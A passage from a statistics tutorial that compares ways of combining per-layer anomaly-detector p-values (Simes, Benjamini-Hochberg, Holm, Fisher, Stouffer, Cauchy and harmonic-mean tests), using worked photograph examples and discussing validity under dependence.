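| Simes p-value | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.045 |

Simes's rule flags A and C. The entry at rank 1 is the Bonferroni p-value, so the Simes p-value can never exceed it. The entry at rank K is the largest p-value, so Simes's rule always flags an input if all its p-values are at most α. The p-values in set B range from 0.03 to 0.10, which is too high for the rule to flag it.

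It may seem surprising that the extra chances to reject don't push the false alarm rate above α. With two scores, the proof is a matter of areas. We can draw the two p-values of a normal input as a random point in a square with sides of length 1, where the probability of landing in a region equals its area. Simes's rule rejects in two cases:

1. The smaller p-value is at most α/2. The point avoids this region only if both p-values exceed α/2, so the area is 1 − (1 − α/2)² = α − α²/4.
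2. The smaller p-value exceeds α/2, but both are at most α. The point then lies in a small square with sides of length α/2 and area α²/4.

The areas of the two regions add up to exactly α, which is the false alarm rate of Simes's rule for two independent tests. At the 5% level, the first region has an area of 0.049375, which is the false alarm rate of Bonferroni's rule, and the second has an area of 0.000625.

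The same equality holds for any number of independent p-values. *Multiple testing* (2026) notes that Fisher's test and the exact version of Bonferroni's share this property. Stouffer's test has it too. These rules therefore have the same total false alarm rate, and they differ on A, B and C because each treats different patterns as extreme.

### Benjamini-Hochberg: return a list

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) uses the Simes cutoffs to decide which individual null hypotheses to reject. For a target level q:

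1. Find the largest rank i for which p(i) ≤ iq/K.
2. Reject the hypotheses with the i smallest p-values. If no rank qualifies, reject nothing.

With five scores and q = 5%, the BH cutoffs are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. For photograph C, we start with the largest p-value and work down: 0.70 is above 0.05, 0.60 is above 0.04 and 0.40 is above 0.03, but 0.018 is below 0.02. BH therefore rejects the score with the p-value of 0.018. It also rejects the one with 0.015, even though 0.015 is above its own cutoff of 0.01, because once a p-value meets its cutoff, BH rejects every smaller one too. This is called a *step-up* procedure.

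For A, BH rejects only the score with the p-value of 0.004. For B it rejects nothing.

Benjamini and Hochberg give an intuitive reason for the rising cutoffs. If we reject every score with a p-value of at most t, we expect at most Kt false rejections. If that cutoff rejects r scores, Kt/r is a rough upper estimate of the share of rejections that are false. BH picks the cutoff that rejects the most scores while keeping this estimate at or below q. In set C, a cutoff of 0.018 rejects two scores with an estimate of 5 × 0.018/2 = 0.045. Also rejecting the third score would raise the estimate to 0.667. Both estimates appear in the Simes table.

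That estimate uses the same data used to choose the cutoff, so it is not a proof by itself. Benjamini and Hochberg prove FDR control by induction on the number of hypotheses, but there is a shorter argument. Let K₀ be the number of true null hypotheses, and let j be any score whose null hypothesis is true. Let Rⱼ be the number of rejections BH would make if we replaced score j's p-value with 0.

1. BH rejects score j exactly when pⱼ ≤ qRⱼ/K, and in that case it makes Rⱼ rejections in total. Raising pⱼ from 0 to a value that is still within this cutoff leaves the same Rⱼ p-values below it.
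2. Rⱼ depends only on the other p-values, so it is independent of pⱼ. Given Rⱼ, BH rejects score j with probability qRⱼ/K.
3. When BH does reject score j, this adds 1/Rⱼ to the share of rejections that are false. The average contribution is (qRⱼ/K) × (1/Rⱼ) = q/K.
4. There are K₀ true null hypotheses, so the FDR is qK₀/K, which is at most q.

### Results at the 5% level

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
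| Fisher | 0.086, pass | 0.0016, flag | 0.029, flag |
| Stouffer | 0.16, pass | 0.0003, flag | 0.047, flag |
| Bonferroni | 0.02, flag | 0.15, pass | 0.075, pass |
| Simes | 0.02, flag | 0.10, pass | 0.045, flag |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | rejects one score, flag | rejects none, pass | rejects two scores, flag |

A has sparse evidence and B has dense evidence, which is why the rules split over them.

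Each photograph triggers at least two of the rules, but flagging whenever any rule does raises the false alarm rate. If the detector runs Fisher's and Simes's rules at 5% each and flags on either, its false alarm rate is above 5% and could be as high as 10%. Choosing the rule with the smaller p-value after seeing the photograph has the same effect. Running each rule at 2.5% keeps the false alarm rate to at most 5%. The detector would still flag A and B, but it would miss C, where the two rules' p-values are 0.029 and 0.045, both above 0.025.

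### Why BH and Simes raise the same alarms

Suppose a detector runs BH on the K scores of one input and flags the input if BH rejects at least one. The following statements are then equivalent:

1. BH rejects at least one score at level q.
2. For at least one rank i, p(i) ≤ iq/K.
3. For at least one rank i, K × p(i)/i ≤ q.
4. The smallest of the numbers K × p(i)/i is at most q.
5. The Simes p-value is at most q.

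Nothing in this chain depends on how the p-values are distributed, so the two detectors agree on every input, even when the p-values are dependent. *The p-filter* (2015) equivalently describes the Simes p-value as the smallest level at which BH rejects anything.

On a normal input every rejection is false, so the FDR and the FWER both equal the probability of any rejection. The BH proof with K₀ = K shows that the FDR is exactly q, so the probability of any rejection is also q. This proves that Simes's test is exact for every K, not just K = 2.

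A detector that its designers describe as controlling the FDR across layers therefore uses, in effect, a Simes test to decide when to raise an alarm. Magesh and colleagues call their method BH-based and flag an image if the method rejects any score. They divide the BH cutoffs by (1 + ε) times the harmonic number, so the detector flags an image exactly when the Simes p-value is at most α divided by that factor.

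The equivalence also limits how much a better version of BH can help with a single alarm. In *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure*, Goeman (2026) constructs closed BH, which rejects everything that BH rejects and sometimes more. It still controls the FDR when the p-values are independent or positively dependent. But for independent p-values, BH already raises a false alarm on exactly 5% of normal inputs at the 5% level, so a procedure that flagged further inputs would exceed the limit. When BH rejects nothing, closed BH therefore also rejects nothing, except for combinations of p-values that have probability zero.

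### What the list guarantees

For photograph C, the operator learns from Simes's test only that something is wrong in at least one of the five layers. BH also flags two specific layers, those with p-values of 0.015 and 0.018.

The guarantee on this list is an average. If two layers respond abnormally to a certain defect and three respond normally, the proof gives an FDR of 5% × 3/5 = 3% for independent p-values, so the share of named layers that are actually normal averages 3% over many photographs with this defect. On any one photograph with two layers named, that share is 0, 50% or 100%, and the operator can't tell which.

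BH can name a normal layer on more than 3% of such photographs. Suppose the two abnormal layers are so extreme that BH always rejects them. They take up the first two ranks, so BH also names a normal layer whenever the smallest of the three normal p-values is at or below the third cutoff, 0.03. With the small added chance of a rejection at the fourth or fifth cutoff, BH names at least one normal layer on about 8.8% of the photographs. The FDR stays at 3% because a list that includes a normal layer usually has one wrong name and two right ones.

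The gap widens with more hypotheses. Hommel considers 100 independent tests at the 5% level, with 50 true null hypotheses and 50 so clearly false that their p-values are almost always tiny. The probability of at least one false rejection is then about 1 − (1 − 51 × 0.05/100)⁵⁰ = 72.5%, while the FDR is 2.5%.

Statisticians call this the difference between weak and strong control of the FWER. *A sharper Bonferroni procedure for multiple tests of significance* (Hochberg, 1988) defines both terms. Weak control limits the probability of a false rejection only when all null hypotheses are true, while strong control limits it whichever of them are true. BH and Simes have weak control for independent p-values. This is enough for an alarm, which is false only if the input is normal and all its null hypotheses are true. An operator who acts on which layers are listed, for example by recalibrating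 a camera whenever the texture layer appears, needs a stronger guarantee.

The guarantee also doesn't apply to parts of the list. Benjamini and Hochberg illustrate their procedure with a trial of two heart-attack treatments that made 15 comparisons. Bonferroni's method rejects three hypotheses, one about allergic reactions and two about bleeding, all with p-values of 0.0019 or less. BH adds a fourth, on mortality, with a p-value of 0.0095 against a cutoff of 0.013. They conclude that the trial now supports the claim of lower mortality. But the FDR describes the whole list of four, and a list can have a low expected share of errors even if its weakest member is often wrong, so the 5% doesn't apply to the mortality result alone.

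*Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) examines whether BH gives a guarantee that holds for every possible selection from its list of rejected hypotheses. Under the constructions it considers, BH gives no useful guarantee of this kind unless it rejects all the hypotheses.

Any single list may contain errors, but counts over many lists can show a designer which scores respond to which kind of input. Magesh and colleagues recorded how often their method rejected each of its 11 scores on different collections of abnormal images, using a network trained to classify small photographs of animals and vehicles. Several scores from layers 2, 3 and 5 often detected images from three collections of scenes and objects but rarely detected photographs of house numbers. The scores from layer 4 were more useful for the house numbers.

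### Holm and Hochberg: lists with family-wise control

The simplest list with strong FWER control comes from Bonferroni's rule, which rejects every score with a p-value of at most α/K. Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, showed that this is needlessly strict. His procedure starts with the smallest p-value:

1. Compare p(1) with α/K. If it is larger, stop and reject nothing.
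2. Otherwise reject that hypothesis and compare p(2) with α/(K − 1).
3. Continue with α/(K − 2), α/(K − 3) and so on, and stop at the first p-value above its cutoff.

The proof uses only the union bound, so it holds under any dependence between the p-values. Suppose K₀ null hypotheses are true. The procedure can reject at most K − K₀ false hypotheses before it reaches the first true one, so the cutoff at that point is at most α/K₀. With probability at least 1 − α, the p-values of all the true hypotheses exceed α/K₀, and the procedure stops before making a false rejection.

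Holm's procedure rejects every hypothesis that Bonferroni's rejects, and often more. Holm's example has ten independent tests, four with no effect, two with a moderate effect (3 standard deviations) and four with a very large one (6 standard deviations). Bonferroni's procedure has about a 44% chance of detecting both moderate effects, and Holm's has about a 57% chance. When used only to decide whether to flag an input, the two procedures flag the same inputs, because Holm's first comparison is the same as Bonferroni's.

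Hochberg's procedure uses the same cutoffs as Holm's but starts with the largest p-value. It works down until it finds a p-value at or below its cutoff, then rejects that hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values. If all five p-values are 0.04, Holm rejects none because 0.04 is above the first cutoff of 0.01, while Hochberg rejects all five because the largest is below 0.05. However, Hochberg's procedure requires an assumption about dependence, since its proof relies on Simes's test being valid.

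| Rank | p-value in C | BH and Simes cutoff | Holm and Hochberg cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.02 | 0.0125 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.0167 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Holm and Hochberg both flag the layer with the p-value of 0.004 in A and no layers in B. They also flag none in C, because no p-value there meets their cutoffs.

*Closed testing*, a principle from Marcus, Peritz and Gabriel (1976), explains what is missing in C. It rejects a score only if a global test at level α rejects every group of scores that contains it. This controls the FWER because a false rejection requires rejecting the group of all true null hypotheses, which happens with probability at most α. If the global test is Bonferroni's, closed testing gives Holm's procedure. Hommel used Simes's test instead and found a more powerful procedure. Hochberg's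 procedure is simpler than Hommel's but slightly less powerful.

In C, closed testing with Simes's test can't flag either of the two suspect layers, whose p-values are 0.015 and 0.018. Without the layer at 0.018, the remaining four have a Simes p-value of 4 × 0.015 = 0.06, so it remains plausible that all four are behaving normally. Without the layer at 0.015, the Simes p-value is 4 × 0.018 = 0.072. But every group that contains both suspects has a Simes p-value of at most 0.045, so the operator can conclude, with the FWER at 5%, that at least one of the two is responding abnormally, though not which one. BH flags both because its guarantee about each layer is weaker.

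The difference in list length can be large. Hommel gives ten p-values: 0.0021, 0.0074, 0.0093, 0.0106, 0.0121, 0.0218, 0.0238, 0.0352, 0.0466 and 0.0605. At the 5% level, the procedures reject the following numbers of hypotheses:

| Procedure | Rejections | What it controls | Assumption about dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 1 | FWER | None |
| Holm | 1 | FWER | None |
| Hochberg | 1 | FWER | Simes's test is valid |
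| Hommel | 3 | FWER | Simes's test is valid |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 8 | FDR | Independence or positive dependence |

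## Check what each rule assumes about dependence

The textbook thresholds for Fisher's, Stouffer's and Simes's rules assume independent p-values, but the p-values from the five layers on the production line are dependent. All five layers process the same photograph, so a slightly soft focus or an odd shadow can raise every score at once. Each layer also computes its features from the previous layer's output, so an oddity at layer 2 tends to reappear at layer 3.

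Dependence changes how often small p-values occur together, but it does not change any single p-value, so 5% of normal photographs still get a p-value of 0.05 or less at each layer. If one harmless shadow raises all five scores, a rule that adds up evidence counts the shadow five times.

### How much the false alarm rate rises

Suppose the z-values of normal photographs follow a joint normal distribution in which every pair of layers has correlation ρ. The variance of their sum consists of K variances of 1 and K(K − 1) covariances of ρ:

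Var(z₁ + ... + z_K) = K + K(K − 1)ρ

Stouffer's rule divides the sum of the K z-scores by √K. The result has a variance of 1 if the scores are independent, but 1 + (K − 1)ρ if every pair has correlation ρ. With five layers and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.73. The 5% threshold of 1.645 is then 0.95 standard deviations above the mean, so 17% of normal photographs exceed it.

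Weak correlations also raise the false alarm rate if there are many layers. A correlation of 0.1 gives a rate of 8% with five layers and 25% with 50.

Fisher's rule is easiest to calculate in the extreme case where all five layers give the same p-value. *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) writes the rule as a threshold on the geometric mean of the p-values. For five scores at the 5% level, that threshold is 0.160. The geometric mean of five identical p-values is that same p-value, so 16% of normal photographs trigger an alarm.

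| Rule at the 5% level, five scores | Independent | Correlation 0.5 | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 4.9% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Simes | 5.0% | at most 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fisher | 5.0% | about 13% | 16% |
| Stouffer | 5.0% | 17% | 23% |

Positive correlation makes Bonferroni's rule too cautious, because the layers' false alarms fall on the same photographs. The false-alarm rate of Simes's rule returns to exactly 5% when the p-values are identical, because its last cutoff flags any photograph whose largest p-value is at most 0.05.

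Correlations can also be negative. *Multiple testing under negative dependence* (Chi, Ramdas and Wang, 2024) gives the example of subtracting the average of a set of independent normal scores from each score. A designer might do this to remove the effect of overall image brightness. The five centred scores of every photograph then add up to zero, so Stouffer's rule never raises an alarm.

### Repairing Stouffer's and Fisher's rules

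Stouffer's rule needs only a different denominator. If rᵢⱼ is the correlation between the z-values of layers i and j on normal inputs, the corrected statistic is

Z = (w₁z₁ + ... + w_K z_K) / √(sum of wᵢwⱼrᵢⱼ over all i and j)

With equal weights, five layers and a correlation of 0.5, the denominator is √15 instead of √5. The quantity under the root is the variance of the weighted sum over normal photographs, so the designer can estimate it directly instead of estimating each correlation. This estimate must exclude abnormal photographs, because they tend to raise several scores together, which would inflate the variance and reduce power.

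This correction assumes that the z-values are jointly normal, which is a stronger condition than each being normal. Suppose the second of two z-values always equals the first or its negative, with equal probability. Each is standard normal and their correlation is zero, so the corrected rule is the same as the textbook one. But their sum is zero half the time and twice the first value otherwise, which gives Stouffer's rule a false alarm rate of 2.5% at the 1% level.

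Morton Brown proposed the standard repair for Fisher's rule in 1975. It replaces the chi-squared distribution with a rescaled one that has the right mean and variance:

1. Each term −2 ln p has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, so F has a mean of 2K under any dependence.
2. The variance of F is 4K plus the covariances of all K(K − 1) ordered pairs of terms. For one-sided normal scores with a non-negative correlation ρ, Brown approximates each covariance by ρ(3.25 + 0.75ρ). The designer can also estimate Var(F) directly from normal photographs.
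3. F then has approximately the distribution of c times a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom, where c = Var(F)/(4K) and d = 8K²/Var(F).

With five layers and a correlation of 0.5, each covariance is 1.81 and the variance of F is 20 + 20 × 1.81 = 56.25. This gives c = 2.81 and d = 3.56, and raises the alarm threshold for F from 18.3 to about 24.6. The method is exact for independent scores (c = 1, d = 10) and for identical ones (c = 5, d = 2), but only approximate in between. For this reason, Vovk and Wang (2018) set such extensions of Fisher's rule aside in *Combining p-values via averaging* and look for rules with an exact guarantee.

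| Photograph | Stouffer, textbook | Stouffer, corrected | Fisher, textbook | Fisher, Brown's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.086 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.0003 | 0.022 | 0.0016 | 0.029 |
| C | 0.047 | 0.17 | 0.029 | 0.10 |

If the layers have a correlation of 0.5, photograph B still triggers both rules, but C no longer triggers either. A designer who sets the alarm threshold from the combined scores of held-out normal photographs needs neither correction.

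### Simes and Benjamini-Hochberg under positive dependence

Simes's test is exact for independent p-values. He checked numerically that it also stays within its level for several positively dependent distributions, and he conjectured that this holds in general, as Sarkar (2008) recounts in *On the Simes inequality and its generalization*. Statisticians now use a condition called *positive regression dependence on a subset* (PRDS). For the scores of one normal input, the subset is all K scores. PRDS concerns events that remain true when p-values rise, such as "layers 2 and 3 both have p-values above 0.3". It requires that for every such event and every layer j, the probability of the event given pⱼ ≤ x never falls as x rises. Roughly, a small p-value at one layer must not make large p-values elsewhere more likely.

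Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001) proved that BH controls the FDR under PRDS. For a normal input, the FDR is the false alarm rate, so BH controls that too. To see why, let R be the number of scores that BH rejects, and let c_r = rα/K be the cutoff at rank r. If we divide each false alarm equally among the rejected scores, each gets a share of 1/R, and the false alarm rate is the sum of the K expected shares.

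1. Score j gets a share of 1/r when R = r and pⱼ ≤ c_r. The probability that pⱼ ≤ c_r is at most rα/K, so the expected share is at most α/K times the sum of P(R = r | pⱼ ≤ c_r) over r = 1, ..., K.
2. Each term in this sum equals P(R ≤ r | pⱼ ≤ c_r) − P(R ≤ r − 1 | pⱼ ≤ c_r).
3. Higher p-values mean fewer rejections, so PRDS applies to the event R ≤ r − 1. Replacing the condition pⱼ ≤ c_r by pⱼ ≤ c_(r−1) in the subtracted term can only make that term smaller and the sum larger. The terms then cancel in pairs and leave P(R ≤ K | pⱼ ≤ c_K), which is 1.
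4. Each expected share is therefore at most α/K, and the K shares add up to at most α.

One-sided p-values from jointly normal scores satisfy PRDS exactly when no pair of scores has a negative correlation. Simes's test can also be valid without normality. Noise in a photograph, for example, might multiply all its scores by a common random factor. Sarkar proves that the test remains valid at levels up to 50% for one such family, the multivariate t distribution with non-negative correlations. This proof replaced Sarkar's earlier, flawed one.

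For a layered detector with one-sided scores, PRDS is therefore plausible but not guaranteed. Converting the scores to p-values preserves PRDS, because with a fixed calibration set a conformal p-value never rises when its score rises. The designer can check for violations by computing the correlations between scores on normal photographs. A clearly negative correlation rules PRDS out, but positive correlations don't prove it unless the scores are jointly normal.

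### The harmonic correction

Without any assumption about dependence, the same division into shares gives a weaker bound. Suppose pⱼ lies between c_(m−1) and c_m. BH can reject score j only if it rejects at least m scores in total, so score j's share is at most 1/m. The p-value falls in this band with probability α/K, and the expected share is therefore at most

(α/K) × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/K)

Adding up K shares gives a false alarm rate of at most αH_K, where H_K is the Kth harmonic number. Multiplying the Simes p-value by H_K, as Hommel's 1983 rule does, makes it valid under any dependence. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that, for lists, running BH at level q/H_K keeps the FDR at or below q under any dependence.

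With five layers, H₅ is 2.283. Multiplying by H₅ raises photograph A's Simes p-value from 0.02 to 0.046, but the rule still flags it. Photograph C's p-value rises from 0.045 to 0.103, so the rule no longer flags it.

Hommel also showed that nobody can reduce the factor, because some pattern of dependence reaches it. For five layers at the 5% level, the pattern is as follows:

| Share of normal photographs | p-values |
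|---|---|
| 5% | one layer at 0.01 or below |
| 2.5% | two layers between 0.01 and 0.02 |
| 1.67% | three layers between 0.02 and 0.03 |
| 1.25% | four layers between 0.03 and 0.04 |
| 1% | all five layers between 0.04 and 0.05 |

In every row the remaining layers have p-values above 0.05. Each layer's p-values are valid on their own, but every photograph in the table triggers Simes's rule, and the shares add up to 11.4%. A real network seems unlikely to produce just enough small p-values to meet each cutoff and no more. Chi and colleagues report that they have rarely seen anyone use the correction, because it reduces power so much. Magesh and colleagues do use it, and with their 11 scores the correction factor is 3.02.

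### Negative dependence costs little

A designer who finds negative correlations can often avoid the full harmonic factor. Chi and colleagues call p-values *weakly negatively dependent* if, for every group of scores and every cutoff t, the group's p-values are no more likely to all be at most t than under independence. Simes's rule can reject at rank k only if some group of k p-values all lie at or below kα/K. Under this condition, each group does so with probability at most (kα/K)^k, and there are C(K, k) ways to choose k scores out of K. The false alarm rate is therefore at most the sum of C(K, k) × (kα/K)^k over all ranks.

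For five scores at the 5% level, rank 1 contributes 5%, rank 2 contributes 10 × 0.02² = 0.4%, and the other ranks together contribute 0.03%, for a total of 5.43%. For any number of scores, the bound is 5.56% at the 5% level and at most 1.26 times the level for levels up to 10%. Running the test at 4.54% keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5%. The real inflation may be much smaller. Hochberg and Rom found a false alarm rate of about 5.01% for two negatively correlated normal scores.

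If some correlations are positive and others negative, neither result applies. For jointly normal scores, Chi and colleagues prove that the false alarm rate divided by the level has a limit of at most 1 as the level approaches zero. They leave open what happens at practical levels such as 5%.

### Two-sided scores and the theorems of 2026

Two-sided p-values are harder to analyse, even for normal scores, because a small p-value can come from either tail. Zhang (2026), in *Exact Simes inequalities for two-sided Gaussian tests*, gives an example with three z-values that always sum to zero, so each pair has a correlation of −0.5. When the first two-sided p-value is 0.62, the probability that at least one of the others is above 0.32 is 85%. When the first is 0.13, that probability rises to 96%. This violates PRDS, which requires that the probability not rise as the first p-value falls.

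PRDS is sufficient for Simes's test but not necessary, and the test may still be valid in such cases. For two tests, this has been a classical result since the 1990s. Zhang proves three further results for two-sided normal tests on normal inputs:

- For every fixed K there is a level below which Simes's test is valid for every correlation matrix. The proof gives no numerical value for that level when K is 3 or more.
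- For three tests, Simes's test is valid at the 5% level for every correlation matrix, including the example above. This proof is computer-assisted.
- For large K, the test is valid if each score is correlated with at most a fixed number of others.

None of these results covers five layers at the 5% level. The result for three tests does not extend to four. The result for large K does not apply either, because every score in a layered network may be correlated with every other. Zhang states that the general inequality remains open.

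In *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence*, Wei (2026) shows that the false alarm rate of Simes's test is at most e (about 2.72) times the level for two-sided normal tests and at most 2e times the level for one-sided ones, whatever the number of tests and their correlations. The harmonic factor comes from adding up the ranks. Wei instead divides the share of p-values at or below t by t, and averages this ratio over all cutoffs t from 0 to s. For a normal input, the average has an expected value of 1, and Wei proves that for two-sided tests it reaches h for some s with probability at most 1/h. Whenever Simes's test rejects at level α, the average reaches at least 1/(eα) for some s, so the test rejects a normal input with probability at most eα.

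At the 5% level, Wei's two-sided bound is 13.6%. The harmonic bound is 11.4% with scores from five layers and 22.5% with 50 scores, and Wei's bound is smaller from nine scores on. For one-sided tests, the harmonic bound is smaller for up to 128 scores. Wei leaves open whether the factor e could be reduced to 1, which would settle the two-sided question.

#### The list of rejected layers

These results concern normal inputs. On an abnormal input, BH can also name the wrong layers, and correlation can do more harm there. For about twenty years, statisticians widely believed that BH controls the FDR for two-sided Gaussian tests under any correlation. Dobriban disproved this in July 2026 in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, using an example that GPT-5.6 Pro found. The example has many tests, and 96% of the null hypotheses are true. One shared random factor moves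 the scores of the true and false nulls in opposite directions. At a target of 1%, the FDR exceeds 1.04%.

Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, explains how this happens. On one data set, the share of rejections that are false is the product of the target level, the proportion of true nulls, and the ratio of true-null p-values below BH's cutoff to the number expected there. At any fixed cutoff this ratio averages 1, whatever the dependence, so correlation can raise the FDR only if BH's cutoff tends to fall where the ratio is high. In Dobriban's example, most of the excess FDR comes from rare values of the shared factor that move the true nulls' test statistics away from zero and those of the real signals towards it.

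The FDR barely exceeds its target in Dobriban's example, but the excess can be larger. Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, constructs cases with a 5% target where the FDR comes arbitrarily close to 6.3% for two-sided tests and 8.1% for one-sided ones. Lei also shows that the worst-case ratio of FDR to target grows without limit as the target approaches zero, so no constant multiple of the target bounds the FDR at all levels.

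Wei proves that the FDR for two-sided tests is at most u(1 + ln(1/u)), where u is e times the target times the proportion of true nulls. At a 5% target, this bound can be as high as 41%, so the worst case for an unlimited number of tests lies between 6.3% and 41%. Lei conjectures the exact rate for very small targets, but nobody has proved it for general correlations. For a detector with five layers, the harmonic bound is much tighter and limits the FDR of the detector's list to 11.4% times the proportion of normal layers.

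### Averages that are valid under any dependence

Bonferroni's and Hommel's rules are not the only ones that need no assumption about dependence. Vovk and Wang study averages of p-values, which need a multiplier to become valid p-values themselves. Twice the arithmetic mean is valid under any dependence. So is e times the geometric mean, and for more than two scores so is e × ln K times the harmonic mean. (The harmonic mean is K divided by the sum of the reciprocals 1/pᵢ.)

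An example with two scores shows why the arithmetic mean needs the factor of 2. Suppose that whenever one p-value is below 0.05, the other is too, and the two add up to exactly 0.05. Each p-value can still be uniform between 0 and 1. The mean is then 0.025 on 5% of normal inputs, so it must be doubled to give the correct combined p-value of 0.05.

The exact multipliers for five scores are 2 for the arithmetic mean, 2.70 for the geometric mean and 3.56 for the harmonic mean:

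| Rule valid under any dependence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| Hommel (2.283 × Simes) | 0.046 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 2 × arithmetic mean | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| 2.70 × geometric mean | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| 3.56 × harmonic mean | 0.069 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

None of the three averages flags any of the photographs at 5%. The arithmetic mean gives the lowest value for B, where all five layers have fairly small p-values, but one large p-value is enough to make the mean too large to flag a photograph.

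The geometric mean of the p-values gives Fisher's statistic F a guaranteed false alarm rate under any dependence. For five scores at the 5% level, this raises the alarm threshold for F from 18.3 to about 40. At the original threshold, the least favourable dependence would give Fisher's rule a false alarm rate of 43%. The union bound gives a simpler guarantee. If F is at least x, at least one of its K terms is at least x/K, and this has probability at most K × e^(−x/(2K)). However, this amounts to multiplying the geometric mean by K, which raises the threshold for five scores to 46. Since the geometric mean is never below the smallest p-value, the resulting p-value is never lower than Bonferroni's.

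A rule that is valid under any dependence and treats all the layers alike can't give photograph B a combined p-value below 0.10, whatever average it uses. That is B's Simes p-value, and *Admissible ways of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (Vovk, Wang and Wang, 2021) proves that no such rule can give a value below the Simes p-value. To see why, imagine a network that gives 10% of normal photographs the p-values 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10 in random order, and gives all the others p-values of 1. Each layer's p-values are valid on their own. A rule that treats the layers alike ignores the order, so it gives all the photographs in that 10% the same combined value, which must be at least 0.10 for the rule to be valid. B's sorted p-values are at least as large as theirs at every rank, so its combined value can't be lower.

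Fisher's and Stouffer's textbook rules gave B far lower p-values, but those values rely on what the designer knows or assumes about dependence. Vovk and colleagues show that some rules can be improved and still be valid. Their grid harmonic rule never gives a higher p-value than Hommel's and sometimes gives a lower one, but like Hommel's, it can't go below the Simes p-value.

### The Cauchy combination and harmonic mean tests

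Two newer tests accept a weaker guarantee in exchange for a looser threshold. The Cauchy combination test, which Liu and Xie proposed in 2020, converts each p-value into tan(π(0.5 − p)) and averages the results. If T is the average, the combined p-value is

p = 0.5 − arctan(T)/π

A uniform p-value converted this way follows the standard Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. The average of independent standard Cauchy variables is also standard Cauchy, as is the average of identical ones. The test therefore has a false alarm rate of exactly 5% whether the p-values are independent or identical. Chen and colleagues prove that among rules that average transformed p-values, only the Cauchy test has this property for every K. Among rules based on sorted p-values, only Simes's rule does.

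A test can be exact when scores are independent and when they are perfectly dependent, but still be invalid in between. Simes's test has been proved valid across the whole range of positive dependence, but the Cauchy test has not. If each pair of scores is jointly normal, the Cauchy test's false alarm rate divided by the level approaches 1 as the level approaches zero, so at the 5% level its false alarm rate is only approximately 5%.

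The harmonic mean test, which Wilson proposed in 2019, compares the plain harmonic mean of the p-values with a threshold. It has the same limiting guarantee, but the threshold must be slightly below the significance level even for independent scores. With two independent scores, flagging when the harmonic mean is at most 0.05 gives a false alarm rate of 5.5%. With five scores under the least favourable dependence, the same threshold would give a false alarm rate of 17.8%.

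| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cauchy combination | 0.020 | 0.054 | 0.041 |
| Harmonic mean, before correction | 0.019 | 0.054 | 0.039 |
| Simes | 0.020 | 0.10 | 0.045 |
| Bonferroni | 0.020 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The Cauchy and harmonic mean values are close here, and Chen and colleagues show that they converge when at least one p-value approaches zero and none is close to 1. They also prove that the harmonic mean always lies between the Simes p-value divided by H_K and the Simes p-value itself.

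The Cauchy test is much more sensitive to large p-values than the harmonic mean. If photograph A's last layer had a p-value of 0.999 instead of 0.80, it would contribute −318 to the Cauchy sum, outweighing the +80 from the layer with a p-value of 0.004, and the combined p-value would rise from 0.020 to 0.99. A conformal p-value of exactly 1 would contribute minus infinity, as in Stouffer's rule. The harmonic mean would barely change, because the reciprocal of a large p-value is close to 1. The harmonic mean is therefore safer for conformal p-values, unless the designer caps them below 1 before applying the Cauchy test.

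The harmonic mean also shows when these tests improve on Bonferroni's rule. It equals Bonferroni's value K × p(1) divided by the sum of the ratios p(1)/pᵢ. This sum is close to 1 if one p-value is far smaller than the rest and equals K if all are equal. It is 1.03 for A, 1.9 for C and 2.8 for B. The gain therefore comes from inputs where several layers give similarly small p-values.

How often normal inputs get extreme scores in several layers at once depends on more than the correlation. If two normally distributed scores have a correlation of 0.5 and one is in its top 1%, the other is also in its top 1% with a probability of 13%. For the top 0.01%, that probability is only 2.3%, and it keeps falling towards zero at stricter levels. At very strict levels, almost every false alarm from such scores therefore comes from a single layer. The actual false-alarm rate of Bonferroni's rule is then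 close to its limit, which leaves the Cauchy and harmonic mean tests little room for improvement. If the scores instead share a random scale, as in the multivariate t distribution, extreme values still occur together far out in the tail. Bonferroni's rule then stays too cautious at every level, and the Cauchy and harmonic mean tests keep an advantage.

A designer who wants a guarantee that holds under any dependence gives up most of this advantage. Chen and colleagues calculated how much the threshold must shrink when the designer stops assuming independence. For 50 scores at the 1% level, it shrinks by a factor of 1.005 for Bonferroni's rule, 4.5 for Simes's rule, 6.6 for the Cauchy test, 6.7 for the harmonic mean and 70 for the geometric mean.

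## Set the alarm threshold from held-out data and check it

A designer with enough normal inputs can avoid this loss. The combined value is a number computed from one input, so the designer can treat it as a new score and rank it among the combined values of held-out normal inputs. The false alarm rate is then correct on average, however the layers depend on each other.

### Rank the combined value

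The method needs two sets of held-out normal photographs. With Fisher's rule, the steps are:

1. Use the first set to learn how the scores at each layer behave, so that the detector can convert any later photograph's five scores to p-values.
2. Compute the five p-values of each photograph in the second set and combine them into Fisher's statistic F.
3. Compute F for a new photograph in the same way. Its final p-value is the conformal p-value of F, with the second set as the calibration set.
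4. Flag the photograph if its final p-value is at most α.

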